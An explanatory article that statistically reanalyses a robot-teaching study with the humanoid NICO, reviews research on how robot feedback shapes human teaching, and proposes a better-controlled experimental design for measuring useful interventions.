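Each picture and its joint positions make one training sample. With enough samples, a neural network can learn which arm position reaches an object seen at a given place. If NICO fails to pick the object up again, it deletes the latest sample and waits for someone to put the object back in its hand. In earlier work, such failures occurred in about one attempt in thirty. To give people more to do, the researchers made NICO fail every two to five attempts.

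Each condition had 12 randomly assigned participants. In one, NICO explained each step aloud, asked for the object and announced its failures. In the other, NICO stayed silent and an experimenter at a nearby table gave almost the same commentary. In both conditions, NICO looked happy or sad after each grasp, and training lasted 10 minutes.

All but one of the participants agreed to video analysis. The researchers counted every time a participant touched the robot or the object, and recorded whether anyone had requested it. Participants intervened without being asked when NICO lost its grip while placing the object, or when the object moved as NICO released it. Most often, they nudged the object into a better position while NICO was reaching for it.

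| Average per person (standard deviation) | Speaking robot | Silent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unasked interactions | 1.08 (1.83) | 0.18 (0.40) |
| Requested interactions | 2.67 (0.98) | 2.91 (1.30) |
| Training samples collected | 6.5 (2.53) | 9.08 (2.63) |

Neither difference in interactions was statistically significant, but Kerzel and colleagues saw a trend towards more engagement with the speaking robot. They suggested that its teachers had prevented some failures, so it had to ask for help less often.

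The interview results were consistent with this. Of the people with the speaking robot, 73.3% felt personally involved, compared with 16.6% of those with the silent one. But 73.3% isn't a possible share of 12 people (it would fit 11 out of 15), so the interview figures warrant some caution. The questionnaires showed no significant differences between the groups.

Two years later, *What's on Your Mind, NICO?* (Kerzel, Ambsdorf and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the group's earlier experiments as evidence about robots that explain themselves, and stated the finding more firmly. It described people as "much more engaged" with the speaking robot and cited the unasked interactions as a "behavioral measure" of this, but didn't mention that the difference had not been significant.

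### Reanalysing the counts

The totals here are calculated from the published averages and don't come from Kerzel and colleagues. An average of 1.08 unasked interactions among 12 people means 13 in total, and an average of 0.18 among 11 people means 2.

The standard deviations also show roughly how the interventions were spread across participants. Only two sets of whole numbers fit the speaking robot's group: either five people stepped in 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, or four people stepped in 5, 4, 3 and 1 times. Either way, two people made 9 of the 13 interventions, and seven or eight of the 12 participants never stepped in unasked (the paper reports half). In the silent robot's group, two people stepped in once each.

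A simple test uses a *Poisson* model, which treats the 15 interventions as independent events. If the robot's speech made no difference, each intervention would have a 12 in 23 chance of coming from the speaking robot's group, because that group supplied 12 of the 23 videos. The probability that 13 or more of the 15 would come from that group is then about 0.006, which looks like strong evidence that speech made a difference.

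But the interventions weren't independent, because someone who has reached in once is more likely to do it again. In a Poisson model the variance equals the mean, but here the variance is 1.83² ≈ 3.35, about three times the mean of 1.08. Repeated interventions by a few people therefore look like a general effect in this test.

Welch's t-test compares people instead of single interventions, and allows the two groups to vary by different amounts:

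t = (1.08 − 0.18) / √(1.83²/12 + 0.40²/11) ≈ 1.7.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.3 fewer interventions per person with the speaking robot to 2.1 more. A t-test isn't ideal for small, skewed counts, but comparing how many people stepped in at all gives no stronger evidence. Four or five of the 12 people with the speaking robot did, compared with two of the 11 with the silent robot. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction more than a fifth of the time.

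We can also estimate how many people a clear answer would take. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.83² + 0.40²) / 0.90² ≈ 34 people.

This is probably too low, because small studies that find a striking difference tend to overestimate it. If the true difference were half as large and the spread stayed the same, each group would need about 136 people.

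### Fewer requests in a slower session

The requested interactions don't support the idea that unasked help prevented failures. The speaking robot made fewer requests per session, but it also got through fewer samples because its speech took time. It made more requests per sample than the silent robot (2.67 / 6.5 ≈ 0.41 against 2.91 / 9.08 ≈ 0.32). This is still true without the one request that started each session (0.26 against 0.21).

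The slower pace affects the unasked interactions too. A sample took about 92 seconds with the speaking robot and 66 seconds with the silent one, so people had more time to notice a badly placed object and reach for it. Some of the extra help may have come from the pauses rather than what NICO said.

The clearest difference in the table is in the number of samples, where the same kind of t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02 in favour of the silent robot. If the researchers had chosen samples per session as their impact measure, they would have concluded that speech slowed training.

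The experimenter's role is also a problem. In the silent condition, an expert stood nearby, operated the robot and told people what to do, so a novice may well have waited for instructions. In the speaking condition, the experimenter was present but said nothing, which left people more room to take the initiative. Since the robot's commentary and the expert's were so similar, the study compared a talking robot with a talking expert, and can't show what people would do without any commentary.

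### Did the extra help teach NICO anything?

An intervention is constructive for learning only if it improves what the robot can later do alone. Kerzel and colleagues state that people's unprompted help improved the samples' quality, but they didn't measure this. After training, NICO demonstrated grasping with a network trained on earlier data, so its performance couldn't depend on how participants had taught it. The researchers had told participants beforehand that NICO would use this network.

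Moving the object can repair a sample, depending on when and how accurately the person does it. Suppose the object rolls two centimetres after NICO lets go. If the person returns it to the same spot before NICO takes the picture, the picture matches the stored joint positions again. If the person puts it back slightly wrong, NICO learns from the sample to reach for the wrong place.

Most of the unasked help came later, while NICO was reaching for the object. By then the picture was already stored, so the help could only affect whether NICO kept the sample, which it deletes after a failed grasp. After a planned failure, the help probably saved a good sample. But if the object had rolled before the picture was taken, the grasp should have failed and NICO would have deleted a bad sample. A nudge that makes the grasp succeed leaves that bad sample in the training set.

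| When the person moves the object | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the picture | Restores the match between picture and joint positions | Creates a mismatch |
| After the picture, with a good sample | Saves it from deletion | None for the sample |
| After the picture, with a bad sample | Saves time | Keeps a sample that NICO would have deleted |

The count gives all of these the same value of 1.

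No single session could have shown an effect on learning, because sessions produced fewer than ten samples on average. In earlier work with one object, the network succeeded in about 86% of grasps after 400 samples. The 12 people with the speaking robot collected 78 samples in total, and the 12 with the silent robot collected 109. The researchers could have pooled the samples by group, trained a separate network on 78 from each, and compared the two networks' grasps. With so few samples the comparison would be rough, but it would measure the robot's learning.

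### Why a higher count can be good or bad news

Researchers interpret frequent intervention in opposite ways. The NICO study treated more unasked help as a sign of confidence and engagement. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) lists the number of human inputs among the common measures of teaching, and cites work that treats frequent intervention as a sign of low trust. The review notes that the time people spend with a robot is similarly ambiguous, because a factory wants its workers to finish teaching quickly, while long sessions with an assistive robot may be a sign of success.

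Both readings can be right, because a count combines several quantities:

unasked interventions = (faults × share noticed × share acted on) + needless interventions.

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row after the first changes one quantity, which raises the count from 5 to 9.

| What changes | Faults | Noticed | Acted on | Needless | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 5 |
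| The robot makes more mistakes | 36 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 9 |
| The teacher watches more closely | 20 | 90% | 50% | 0 | 9 |
| The teacher is readier to help | 20 | 50% | 90% | 0 | 9 |
| The teacher distrusts good movements | 20 | 50% | 50% | 4 | 9 |

The intervention count can also stay the same even when the robot's behaviour has an effect, because changes in how often people notice faults and how often they act on them can cancel out. If a robot's speech made people notice 90% of its faults but reassured them so much that they acted on only 28% of those, the count would still be 5.

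The number of interventions also depends on what people think their job is. The people supervising Korkmaz and Bıyık's robot arm were there to correct it, and they intervened often. NICO's teachers were there mainly to hand over the object when asked, and most did nothing else. When so few people help without being asked, one unusually active person can decide the result.

### When a robot's feedback changes the teaching

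Experiments on *robot feedback*, the signals that show a teacher what the robot has understood, give better evidence that a robot's behaviour affects its teachers. Most of these experiments are about demonstrations rather than interventions, but they show that the amount of teaching may be a poor measure of its value.

People may teach more because the robot seems to be getting the task wrong. Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, asked 59 adults to show a humanoid robot eight everyday actions, such as wiping a window with a sponge or hanging up a phone. After each demonstration, the robot either copied the whole movement or moved the object straight to its final position. People could then repeat the demonstration as often as they liked. They gave an average of 2.64 demonstrations when the robot copied only the end position, and 1.56 when it copied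 the whole movement.

The average number of demonstrations was highest, at 2.99, when the robot skipped the movement in actions like wiping, where the movement is the goal. The extra demonstrations couldn't change the robot's responses, because it wasn't learning and always responded to a given action in the same way. A researcher who measured engagement by the number of demonstrations would have preferred the robot that appeared to misunderstand.

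People's first demonstrations of the actions lasted 9.0 seconds on average when the robot's eyes followed the object, compared with 6.7 seconds when it stared at a fixed point. But demonstrations were nearly as long (8.9 seconds) when its eyes moved randomly, so people may have been responding to the robot because it seemed alive rather than because it seemed to understand.

More teaching can even accompany worse learning. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 87 people taught an on-screen character to sort objects into three bins. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest one, and objects further away in the bin of the same shape. Each person taught once without feedback and once with feedback, in which the character moved to the bin it expected before the person's choice appeared. A wrong guess showed the teacher what the character still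 had to learn.

The effect depended on what the character could learn.

| The learner at the start | Number of examples with feedback | Final performance with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly expects the closest bin | No clear change | Better |
| Has no expectation | No clear change | No clear change |
| Can't represent shape | More | Worse |

In the last case, people kept giving examples of a rule that the character could not learn, though feedback eventually helped them realize this. People taught more only where teaching was futile, and taught about the same amount where feedback improved the result.

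Huang and colleagues repeated the biased case with a real robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. Nine of the 17 students understood the gesture. They chose more examples of the rule that the robot had trouble learning, and the robot learned better. The other eight thought the robot was nodding or just looking around, and their teaching didn't improve in the same way. The number of examples didn't change significantly in either group. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, though it would presumably have helped the other eight too.

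Feedback that people misread may be worse than none. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz describe a pilot study in which a robot asked about coloured shapes by pointing, looking and lighting up its ears. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures didn't recognize them as questions. On average, 29.67% of their examples taught the robot nothing new, compared with 15.63% for two people whose robot made no such gestures. They also took longer, about 32 minutes compared with 25. The study had only nine participants, so these figures only suggest what could happen, but they are a reason not to assume that a longer or busier session is better.

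Corrections can go wrong in the same way. In a case study by Habibian and colleagues, 12 people physically corrected a robot arm that was learning to assemble a chair with HG-DAgger. When they could judge only from the arm's movement, they misidentified the chair leg it was working on 35% of the time. Someone might pull the arm to the right-hand leg while it was correctly reaching for the left-hand one. With a screen or a headset that showed the arm's intended positions, they always identified the correct leg, and the arm placed the legs more accurately after their corrections. Simply counting corrections would not have distinguished those meant for the wrong leg from those meant for the correct one.

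The effect of teaching quality is easiest to see when the amount of teaching is fixed. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach a robot arm to carry a mug upright, low over the table, and away from a laptop and people. Each person gave three demonstrations per task under each of three conditions. The arm either only asked for demonstrations, first showed what it had learned so far, or named the goal it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop.

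The researchers then measured how well the learned reward picked out good movements, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.021 when the arm named its uncertainty, and fell by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions. The changes are small, and part of the gain may come from the training method, which gave extra weight to the named goal only when people had heard the explanation. Still, the number of demonstrations was the same throughout, so counting them couldn't have shown these differences.

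### What recent experiments measure instead

Wang and colleagues' experiment with competent and incompetent robot arms shows that interventions can measure the effect of a robot's behaviour if researchers count missed and unnecessary corrections separately. However, the experiment varied only how well the arm performed and how it moved, not whether it spoke.

Several recent studies vary what a robot communicates, but use measures other than intervention counts. In *CoRI* (2025), 16 people experienced a robot that explained its intended movements, one that used a standard phrase and one that said nothing. They rated how well they understood and could predict each one. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) compares ways for a robot to interact during a shared task, and measures trust with a 21-item questionnaire.

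*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) comes closer to counting interventions. In the study, 25 people steered a robot arm by joystick, in most conditions with help from software that guessed what they wanted. In both tasks, 88% of people preferred an interface with visual or auditory feedback to one without any. The researchers logged every joystick input, but in shared steering a joystick movement is the normal way to operate the arm, so the number of inputs isn't a count of interventions.

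A person may rate a talking robot as easy to understand and still never step in to help it. A study of whether a robot's speech changes how people teach it therefore needs to record what people do and distinguish useful help from their other actions.

### A design that could answer the question

Kerzel and colleagues planned to control participants' initiative more tightly in later studies. The following design is one way to do that, using the cup arm from earlier sections and example numbers.

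The two versions of the robot should differ only in speech. Both follow the same recorded movements, mistakes included, so they are equally competent. The silent arm pauses for as long as the other one speaks. Written instructions tell participants that they may move the arm or the cup at any time. The experimenter then leaves the room, as the researcher did in *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, so that nobody waits for an expert's approval. A third group could read the robot's words on a screen, which would show whether the voice matters or only the information.

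Each person should meet only one version of the robot, because someone who gets used to reaching in with the talking one will probably keep doing so with the silent one.

The session should end after a fixed number of attempts instead of a fixed time. Suppose the arm makes 40 attempts and requests help in 4 of them, using a lamp in both versions. Of the other 36, 10 would fail without help and 26 would succeed. Every participant then has the same opportunities to step in, and each intervention falls into one of three known categories.

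| What the person does | Category | Report as a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in unasked when the attempt would have failed | Needed correction | 10 planned failures |
| Lets such an attempt fail | Missed correction | 10 planned failures |
| Changes an attempt that would have succeeded | Unnecessary correction | 26 planned successes |
| Helps after the lamp lights up | Requested intervention | 4 requests |

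Researchers should also record whether the cup reached the shelf after each needed correction, since a person can step in at the right moment and still drop the cup. They should separately count touches that change nothing. Kerzel and colleagues' definition included any contact with the robot or the object, so a hand resting on NICO's arm would have counted the same as a needed correction.

The people who code the videos shouldn't know which version they are watching. Removing the sound mostly ensures this, because the arms move identically, and the researchers can crop out any screen. Two coders should work independently, using rules agreed in advance for when one intervention ends and the next begins.

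The NICO figures show why the statistical model must allow for people who never step in. This table compares three models, each fitted to the speaking robot's group.

| Model | What it assumes | Expected number of people, out of 12, with no unasked interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Everyone has the same underlying rate | 4.1 |
| Negative binomial | People's rates vary widely | 6.7 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | Some people never step in, and the rest share one rate | 8.1 |

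The actual number was seven or eight, so the Poisson model fits poorly. The other two models fit about equally well but imply different explanations for the counts. In the zero-inflated model, about a third of people are willing to step in, and they do so an average of three times each. A robot's speech could therefore increase interventions by making more people willing to step in or by making willing people step in more often. Twelve people are far too few to tell which model is right.

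A count model of this kind suits the touches, which have no natural maximum. In each planned attempt, a person either corrects the robot or doesn't, so a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each person is better for needed and unnecessary corrections. Researchers should name one main measure before they start, such as the share of planned failures that people step in to correct. If that share averaged 40% with the silent arm and 60% with the talking one, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between people, they would need about 35 people per group to detect the difference.

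Finally, the researchers should test what the robot learned. The arm doesn't learn during the session, so the opportunities stay equal, but nobody sees a correction take effect. Afterwards, the researchers can train a separate policy on each person's corrections, from the same starting point, and test each policy on the same new set of cups without help. They should then repeat the comparison with equal amounts of correction data from each person, to check whether any difference is due to the quality of the corrections or their number. The talking arm might receive twice as many needed corrections and still perform no better without help, if the extra ones only showed it again how to right a tilting cup.
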